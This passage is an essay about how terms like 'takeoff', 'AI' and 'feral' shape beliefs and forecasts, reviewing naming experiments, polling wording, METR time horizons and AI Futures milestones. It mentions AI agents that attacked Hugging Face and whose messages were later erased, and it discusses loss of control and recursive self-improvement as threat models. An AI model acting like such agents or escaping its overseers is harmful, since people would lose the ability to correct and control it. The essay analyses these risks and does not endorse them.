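In the 2011 experiments that put the metaphor first, the gap was 17 or 18 points, whether people wrote their own solution or chose what to investigate from a list. According to Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the effect was about the same size in their 2013 experiments, in which people chose from five policies. The gap was much smaller or absent in the experiments of 2014 and 2015, and the type of task does not explain why. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor made a bigger difference than political party. But in the 2015 experiment, 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the one between "beast" and "virus".

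### The same system under different names

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments on the names of decision-making software. In the first, 397 people, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms and rated what it referred to on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated "artificial intelligence" as less controllable (3.52) than a "computer program" (3.91) or a "computer" (4.22), and gave it higher ratings for human qualities than most of the other terms. But participants saw no description of a system, so they may have been picturing different things, and a desktop computer is easier to control than many AI systems.

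The second experiment kept the system the same but varied its name. Each of 622 participants read a story about a decision affecting an employee named Chris. In one story, the decision-maker used records of past breakdowns to assign him a machine part to check. In the other, it judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The decision-maker was either a manager or a system with one of six technical names, and participants rated how much they trusted it on a scale from 1 to 7.

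| Name of the decision-maker | Trust when it assigns maintenance | Trust when it judges calls |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.38 | 4.61 |
| Computer program | 5.28 | 2.66 |
| Robot | 5.14 | 3.04 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Automated system | 4.86 | 2.77 |
| Algorithm | 4.73 | 3.06 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.60 | 3.67 |

People trusted software that judged calls most when it was called a "sophisticated statistical model" and least when it was called "artificial intelligence", but they trusted software that assigned maintenance least when it was called a statistical model. A company therefore can't make its software more trusted simply by avoiding the term "AI". The task also mattered more than the name. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was about 2.5 points lower when it judged calls than when it assigned maintenance, while the largest gap between two names for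 the same task was 1.2 points.

The names affected ratings of trust and fairness, but not answers to a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just. In the first experiment, the names also made no significant difference to how well people thought the technology would perform 13 tasks compared with a human. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have made people think of every term as "not a human". Each combination of name and task had only 40 to 48 participants, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

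A researcher's choice of term could also determine whether a study appears to confirm earlier work. Min Kyung Lee had found no significant difference between people's trust in an "algorithm" and in a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but people trusted an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" significantly less than a manager.

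Langer and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public, so the term "artificial intelligence" may suggest different things now. A new version of the experiment could test whether Trump's term "Super Intelligence" makes people trust the technology more.

### The metaphors people choose for themselves

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for their own metaphors rather than giving them one. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. The most common were a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent), a search engine (9 per cent), an assistant (8 per cent) and a robot (8 per cent). About 1 per cent compared AI to a god and 0.5 per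 cent to a thief.

None of the 20 groups was about explosions, aircraft, reactors or races. The closest group, which accounted for 2 per cent, was a living thing that grows, possibly beyond human control. One participant, whose answer was grouped with the animals, compared AI to a tame wolf that "is really cool but has potential to be dangerous". However, participants were asked how AI works, and asking where it is heading might have produced more of the terms forecasters use.

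People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Age, sex, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey together explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding people's metaphors, and scores for how warm, competent and human-like these made AI seem, raised this to 21 per cent. This does not show that the metaphors affected trust. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators, for example, may distrust AI first and call it a thief afterwards.

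Cheng and colleagues also found that the share of metaphors that made AI seem human rose by 34 per cent over the period. Average warmth rose by 41 per cent, while average competence fell by 8 per cent. They used language models to score the answers, and some of the scores are odd, such as "Shoddy thief" being rated warm and "Like an imaginary friend" cold. Such errors matter less in an average of thousands of answers, but they are a reason not to rely much on the exact percentages.

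### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics often say that talk about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether such talk caused the hype and investment that critics blame on it. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts that warnings could distract people somewhat if they were very abstract, concerned only future systems, and explicitly played down current harms.

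Hoes and Gilardi tested how existential-risk narratives affect individuals. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, they found that people who read these narratives became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. This is evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about current harms.

The finding is weaker evidence about institutions. A person can be very worried about both biased hiring software and extinction, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon may have time to examine only one of them. The review notes that the finding does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An experiment could come closer to measuring such trade-offs by asking each participant to divide a $100 million budget between present and future dangers.

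Hoes and Gilardi's experiment also differs from the one on beasts and viruses because a narrative about extinction makes a claim that some readers have not heard before, and the claim itself may change their minds. The result shows that people respond to such warnings, but not whether "loss of control" would alarm them more or less than a plain description of the same event.

### Comparing polls

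An AI poll that uses only one wording cannot show whether another would have changed the answers. Quinnipiac University's figure for "stricter guardrails", for example, does not show how many people would have wanted "stricter laws". Comparing two firms' polls does not isolate the effect of wording, because the polls may also differ in their date, sample and earlier questions. To measure that effect, a pollster has to give each wording to a random half of the same sample.

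In a classic American experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62 per cent of one group said the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent of another group said it should "forbid" them, although the two answers amount to the same policy. Pollsters may well find a similar gap if they ask one group whether governments should "prohibit" superintelligence and another whether governments should "not allow" it.

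"Pause", "slow down" and "pace" are harder to compare because they can refer to different policies. If 60 per cent of people supported slowing AI down and 45 per cent supported a pause, the gap might exist because some people prefer the milder measure. To isolate the effect of the word, a pollster could describe the same measure to everyone, such as a six-month ban on companies training more powerful models, and call it a "pause" for half the sample and a "speed limit" for the other half.

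### Lasting beliefs and law

Langer and colleagues' experiments show that what an AI system is called can change people's survey answers about it, at least for some tasks. None of these studies shows that wording changes lasting beliefs about AI. Langer's two experiments took participants about four and eight minutes, with no later follow-up. Cheng and colleagues tracked opinion for more than a year but did not control which words people heard. Outside experiments, people also hear competing terms from different speakers, and the effects may cancel out.

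There are case histories but no experiments to support the claim that wording shifts law. LawAI describes a case from the Soviet Union, where campaigners in the early 1950s denounced cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers came to regard computers as "tools to think with" rather than thinking machines, and research moved towards managing large systems. The Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. But the denunciations were part of a wider campaign against American ideas, which could have held the field back whatever it was called.

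Researchers could test part of the legal claim by giving a few hundred judges the same invented lawsuit over a chatbot's false statement. Half would read a brief comparing the chatbot to a search engine, and the rest would read one comparing it to a newspaper columnist. If the two groups ruled differently, the analogy would have changed the outcome. Legislatures are harder to study this way because researchers cannot randomly assign wording to them.

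### An experiment on "takeoff", "criticality" and "breakout"

None of these studies varied the words "takeoff", "criticality", "breakout", "rogue", "escape" or "race". An experiment that did could borrow its design from the disputed studies of crime metaphors. All participants would read that AI systems already do some of the research that produces new AI systems, and that within a few years this research could become ten times as fast over 18 months. Four groups would each read a different version of one sentence, saying that AI research could "take off", "explode", "go critical" or "speed up". A fifth group would read that it could "speed up alarmingly", because Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected that a control without a metaphor is also duller. The rest of the text would avoid related imagery, such as runways, fuses or reactors.

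The questions should be about what each word implies: whether governments could still stop the process after it had begun, whether people would notice when it began, who would be responsible for the result, and by what year new laws would have to be in force. If "explode" works as its critics fear, fewer people who read that word should think that governments could stop the process. Half of each group could also read a definition of the word, which would show whether a definition removes the effect.

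To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 8 points, such as 61 against 53 per cent, researchers would need about 600 people in each group, or 3,000 for five groups. To detect a gap of 4 points, they would need about 2,400 in each. Adding the definitions would double these numbers. To find out whether any effect lasts, researchers would have to ask the same people again a month later, and recruit extra participants at the start because some would drop out.

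"Breakout" needs a different text because it describes people who break an agreement. One group would read that a treaty leaves a "breakout time" of one year, and another would read that a government would need one year to build the forbidden system if it decided to cheat. The researchers should then ask who would be breaking out, since some readers of the first version may think it is the AI.

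## Forecasters' replacements for takeoff

Wording affects forecasts too. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people in every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could take over every human occupation. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so the answers depended heavily on the question's wording. Because people define AGI so differently, the group has largely given up the term and uses narrower milestones.

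### The AI Futures Project's milestones

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent that December. An accompanying paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), divided the months in between into stages. The group revised the definitions in December 2025.

| Milestone | April 2025 | Since December 2025 |
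|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC), now automated coder (AC) | Does a company's coding 30 times as fast as its best coder, in 30 times as many copies as it has researchers | Replaces the company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the best researcher's job, with the same speed and number of copies | Matches the best researcher and makes human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median | Same gap, without the required speed and copies |
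| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Not used | At least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best professional by twice as much as the best exceeds the median, at every cognitive task | Same gap, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The old coding milestone was much more demanding than the automated coder. A company with 100 researchers would have needed 3,000 copies of an AI, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best coder and together producing as much as 90,000 such coders. An automated coder only has to match the company's existing human coders.

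Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated a "progress multiplier" for each stage, meaning how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than without it. They put it at 5 for SC, 25 for SAR, 250 for SIAR and 2,000 for ASI. They thought people would need 19 years to get from SAR to SIAR without AI's help or extra computing power. That work would take about nine months at 25 times the human pace and less than one month at 250 times. The multiplier rises during this stage, and their median forecast for the stage's length was about four months.

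Someone who doubts the scenario can say which of these numbers is wrong. For example, a critic might accept that AI will soon write all the code but think it will need another decade to learn to choose good experiments. Critics can only deny an "explosion" as a whole, because the word doesn't divide the process into stages.

### How the forecasts moved

The group's December 2025 model predicted the superhuman coder three to five years later than the earlier 2025 model had. The comparison used the old definition of that milestone for both models. In the five-year version of the comparison, about two years of the difference came from expecting AI to help less before the milestone. The old model had neglected diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, as did counting the computing power that experiments need. Other revised estimates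 accounted for the rest.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. One of several reasons was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80 per cent reliability, from those that take a person three years to those that take one.

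In a comment on the update, the AI Futures Project showed how much such a threshold matters. Lifland's threshold was 125 years of human work. When he raised the threshold in Kokotajlo's version of the model from 1 year to 125, the date moved from October 2028 to December 2029. That increase requires about seven doublings of task length, which would take 31 months at the current rate of one every four and a half months. The date moved by only 14 months because the doublings get faster in the model. People whose definitions of a term differ by a factor of 125 can therefore still agree on the date to within about a year, but only if they also accept that acceleration.

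By August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought that task length had "huge weaknesses" as a test for automated coding, and that perhaps no finite length would do. Its preferred test became coding uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI than without it. The group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

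Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. With these values, the formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months until AC. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4, which would shorten this to 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study that METR itself considered biased downwards, would lengthen it to about 45 months. The new definition is clearer than the old one, but nobody has measured today's uplift well.

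The August update also made explicit that the dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, a condition listeners will miss if they hear only "2028". If a government slowed AI down, that would not prove these forecasts wrong.

Readers of the April update had questioned the milestone, which the group had described as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reader objected that no company faces this choice, so nobody can settle whether the point has passed. The group acknowledged the weakness and asked for a better idea. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll, which outsiders could at least check if companies published both. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty,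 which is that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen in one recognisable event. Milestones replace the single threshold in "takeoff" with several, and each may be just as hard to notice.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, which has no threshold of this kind, is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR describes the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

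A technical note by METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is 3 hours and the 98 per cent horizon is about 15 minutes. If β is 0.5 instead, the 80 per cent horizon is 45 minutes. Two systems with the same 50 per cent horizon can therefore differ greatly in how much work someone would trust them with.

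A system with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes, and the figure applies only to the kind of task tested. Another note by METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that one Claude model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast 50 per cent horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. Its forecast for the 90 per cent horizon on such tasks was more like hours or days.

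Despite these limits, forecasters can use the measure to state a trend that may turn out to be wrong. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since GPT-2 at 196 days. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her January forecast, based on that trend, was a 50 per cent horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

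She did not take the number literally, because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had few very long tasks, and METR had only guesses of how long many of those take humans. When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, it also fails too few for METR to tell at what task length its success rate drops to half. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, which does not imply that AI had stopped improving.

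Statisticians have since found problems at shorter time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers could change an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is therefore better established than any individual horizon, at least for the kind of task METR uses.

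Whether it holds for ordinary work is a separate dispute. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show far shorter horizons. He also found that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. He blames the need for tasks that a program can grade, because such tasks leave out much of the mess of real work.

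METR's update that month partly addressed this criticism. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

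### Years of progress per calendar year

A time horizon describes what AI can do in a test. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposed another unit to describe AI's effect on the world. Her baseline is the average rate at which people improved physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, over about the last 20 years. She then asks how many years of progress at that rate each field would make in one calendar year if AI did all the scientists' intellectual work.

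In the fast view she describes, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months, weeks or days, it produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. In the slow view, the feedback loop needs automated factories as well as automated research, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics instead think AI will only make research modestly faster or keep it from slowing down.

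The rates below are my illustrations, because Cotra does not give one for each view. If a fast takeoff produces 300 years of progress in three months, the rate is 300 ÷ 0.25 = 1,200 years of progress per calendar year. A slow takeoff might reach 50, and a sceptic might expect 1.2.

| View | Years of progress per calendar year | Time from the technology of 2100 to that of 2200 | Value of a six-month lead |
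|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1,200 | 1 month | 600 years |
| Slow | 50 | 2 years | 25 years |
| Sceptical | 1.2 | 83 years | 7 months |

The last two columns show why people who agree on when AGI will arrive can disagree about what would follow. A country with weapons 600 years ahead of its rivals' could presumably dictate terms to them, but a seven-month lead would not be enough. Measuring takeoff in years of progress also shows that "slow" is misleading, since 50 years of progress in one year would be faster than any in history.

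Converting real events into years of progress is easy only where progress can be measured. If batteries have been storing 8 per cent more energy per dollar each year, a year in which the figure doubles counts as nine years of progress (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.08). For an invention that nobody has made, there is no record of how long people would have taken, so a forecast of "centuries" of progress is a guess about how fast human scientists would have worked as well as about AI. An average can also hide large differences between fields. AI might produce 50 years of progress in software for designing spacecraft but only five in spacecraft, because somebody still has to build and launch them.

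### Three feedback loops

Cotra's two takeoffs differ in which part of the economy has to speed up. Researchers at Forethought have named these parts. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that go into the next AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs chips that each provide more computing power. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build the factories and make more chips.

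The gains from the three loops multiply. If software becomes four times as efficient, each chip becomes one and a half times as powerful, and the number of chips doubles, AI developers have 12 times as much effective computing power. If the software improvements then run out, the other two loops can still increase that power.

The loops also run at different speeds. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrated on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. The December 2025 model left out AI's effect on hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. When Lifland allowed for these and a few other omissions, he raised his estimate of the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 per cent, but within one year only from 26 to 30 per cent. In his view, faster chip-making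 could restart a stalled takeoff but would seldom produce a very quick one.

The AI Futures Project isolates one part of the software loop by asking what would happen if only "research taste" improved, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The median estimate in the December 2025 model was 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months at the first ratio and 45 at the second. The group still gave a 38 per cent chance that the doublings would get faster.

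A speaker who predicts "an explosion" could mean any of these loops, and each would call for different precautions. A software loop could run inside one company's existing data centres, where only auditors would see it. A production loop needs land, electricity and machinery, so foreign governments could observe it and local ones could refuse permission to build. The loops are harder to separate in practice, because better software helps engineers design chips, and new chips can make new kinds of software worthwhile.

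### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now helps build AI, but not that this leads to a takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, gains that grow from one model to the next, and no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

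He describes three kinds of friction. First, agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the last stage of training lies in the final 1 to 3 per cent of performance. Second, people control the money and computers, and will not let AI experiment alone with billions of dollars' worth of resources. Third, extra agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher who gains a lot from four agents may gain little more from 40, and few people could think of 400 useful tasks a day.

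Lambert illustrates the last point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share s of the work can be split between n workers and the rest cannot, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/n)

With s at 90 per cent, ten agents make the work 5.3 times as fast, 100 agents make it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast.

The main reply is that AI may also take over the part that cannot be split. The August update from the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. The roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which METR attributes mostly to AI, also counts against Lambert. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR saw no bottleneck that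 would stop a further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the bottleneck finding, because Anthropic removed that analysis from the published report. METR's finding that AI-designed evaluations were useless supports Lambert, however.

His prediction of linear progress is also hard to test until someone chooses a scale. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective computing power adds the same number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so exponential growth in effective computing power appears as a straight line on the index. Someone could therefore call the same years of progress linear or exponential, depending on which measure they used.

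"Lossy" comes from data compression, where a lossy copy is worse than the original, and one reader disliked the word for that reason. Lambert uses it to mean that part of the effort is lost, and he still expects every model to be better than the last.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast takeoff more completely. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. They use "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology. A reader could accept the description but doubt the prediction, although the name covers both.

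Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on separating stages that the term "takeoff" combines. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations decide to use them and rearrange their work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. They expect people to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They want governments to build resilience, and they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

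Critics can answer that if AI speeds up research inside the company that built it, the company does not have to wait for the rest of society to adopt it, because it already has the computers and the staff. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also did their damage before most of them had become products. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for hospitals and law firms than for AI laboratories. It also leaves open whether people would stay in control during decades of adoption, which writers on gradual disempowerment doubt.

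If governments take drastic measures to restrict AI and it turns out to be normal, they lose some of its benefits and may concentrate power in a few hands. But if they treat it as normal and are wrong, they may have no chance to correct the mistake. Calling AI "normal" doesn't establish how likely each case is. The word may also lead a casual listener to think that little will change, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe.

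### Feral technology

After the Hugging Face attack, the Oxford researchers Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez suggested borrowing the word "feral" from farming. *Is AI becoming feral?* (November 2026) defines something feral as originally tame but later out of control and "worse than wild". Their example is the goats that people brought to islands, where the animals escaped and destroyed the vegetation.

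They apply the word to whole systems of technology and the societies around them. Gutenberg used his press to print a Latin Bible, but within decades reformers were printing cheap pamphlets that contributed to religious revolt. The telegraph helped create international finance, with its cycles of speculation and collapse. On this view, AI's danger comes as much from markets and institutions as from any one model.

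Ravetz and colleagues warn that attempts to control a feral system can make it more dangerous, because a hurried patch may push the behaviour somewhere less visible. OpenAI's repair in early July, which erased the agents' messages, may be an example. Ravetz and colleagues recommend watching for weak signals, listening to critics, rehearsing unlikely scenarios and taking reversible steps.

Their own history supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. By their account, the English crown regained control of Bible printing with the King James version, so an institution tamed the technology by controlling it. The comparison with goats also fits some cases better than others, since a goat on an island feeds itself, whereas an AI model runs on computers that somebody pays for. And "feral", like "loss of control", assumes that somebody once had the technology under control. But "feral" is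 better than "rogue" at reminding people to ask who introduced the technology, just as they might ask who brought goats to an island.

### The vocabularies compared

| Vocabulary | What people measure | Is there a threshold? | What it implies about control | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures milestones | AI's skill at coding, research and then everything else | Several | People give up the work in stages | AI Futures Project; a METR researcher has published a simpler version of its model |
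| Time horizon | Length of tasks, in human working time | None, apart from the chosen success rate | Nothing directly | METR, the AI Futures Project, many commentators |
| Years of progress per year | Speed of technology, by field | None | How long people have to respond | Cotra; Chan and colleagues use a similar unit for AI itself |
| Three loops | Gains from software, chip design and chip production | One for each loop, where it sustains itself | Which activities to watch | Forethought; the AI Futures Project also separates software from hardware |
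| Lossy self-improvement | Nothing specified | None | People remain the bottleneck | Lambert |
| AI as normal technology | Adoption as well as invention | None | People and organisations keep it | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Feral technology | Nothing specified | Yes, but unclear where | Control can backfire | Ravetz and colleagues |

METR's vocabulary has spread furthest. A progress report by METR (2026) uses the simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, so the two organisations also borrow from each other. Time horizons are widely used partly because METR publishes a number that anyone can quote, and their wide use does not show that people interpret the number correctly.

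### What precision costs

"Takeoff" is easy to remember, but few people outside the field could explain the difference between SAR, SIAR and TED-AI. A partner at a European venture fund commented on the December 2025 model that well-educated friends gave up on the forecasters' work at once because of the acronyms. MIT Technology Review likewise found that people often misread METR's original graph. Journalists who have only a sentence for the subject will probably keep writing "explosion".

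Definitions that depend on a test also become less usable over time. In December 2025 Kokotajlo noted that METR's tasks become exponentially more expensive as they get longer, because somebody has to pay experts to do them first. He worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, when it would matter most whether horizons were growing steadily or shooting upwards. The warning about readings above 16 hours came within months.

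Forecasters can replace a measure that is no longer useful, but then old and new figures are hard to compare. The AI Futures Project has changed its coding milestone once and its method for predicting that milestone twice in about 16 months, while METR has replaced its task suite and corrected an error in its curve-fitting. Good never tied his term "intelligence explosion" to a measurement, so it never needed this kind of revision. To describe Opus 4.6 precisely, a forecaster has to write "about 12 hours at 50 per cent success on METR's software tasks, with a range of 5 to 66", and the next model may need a different test.
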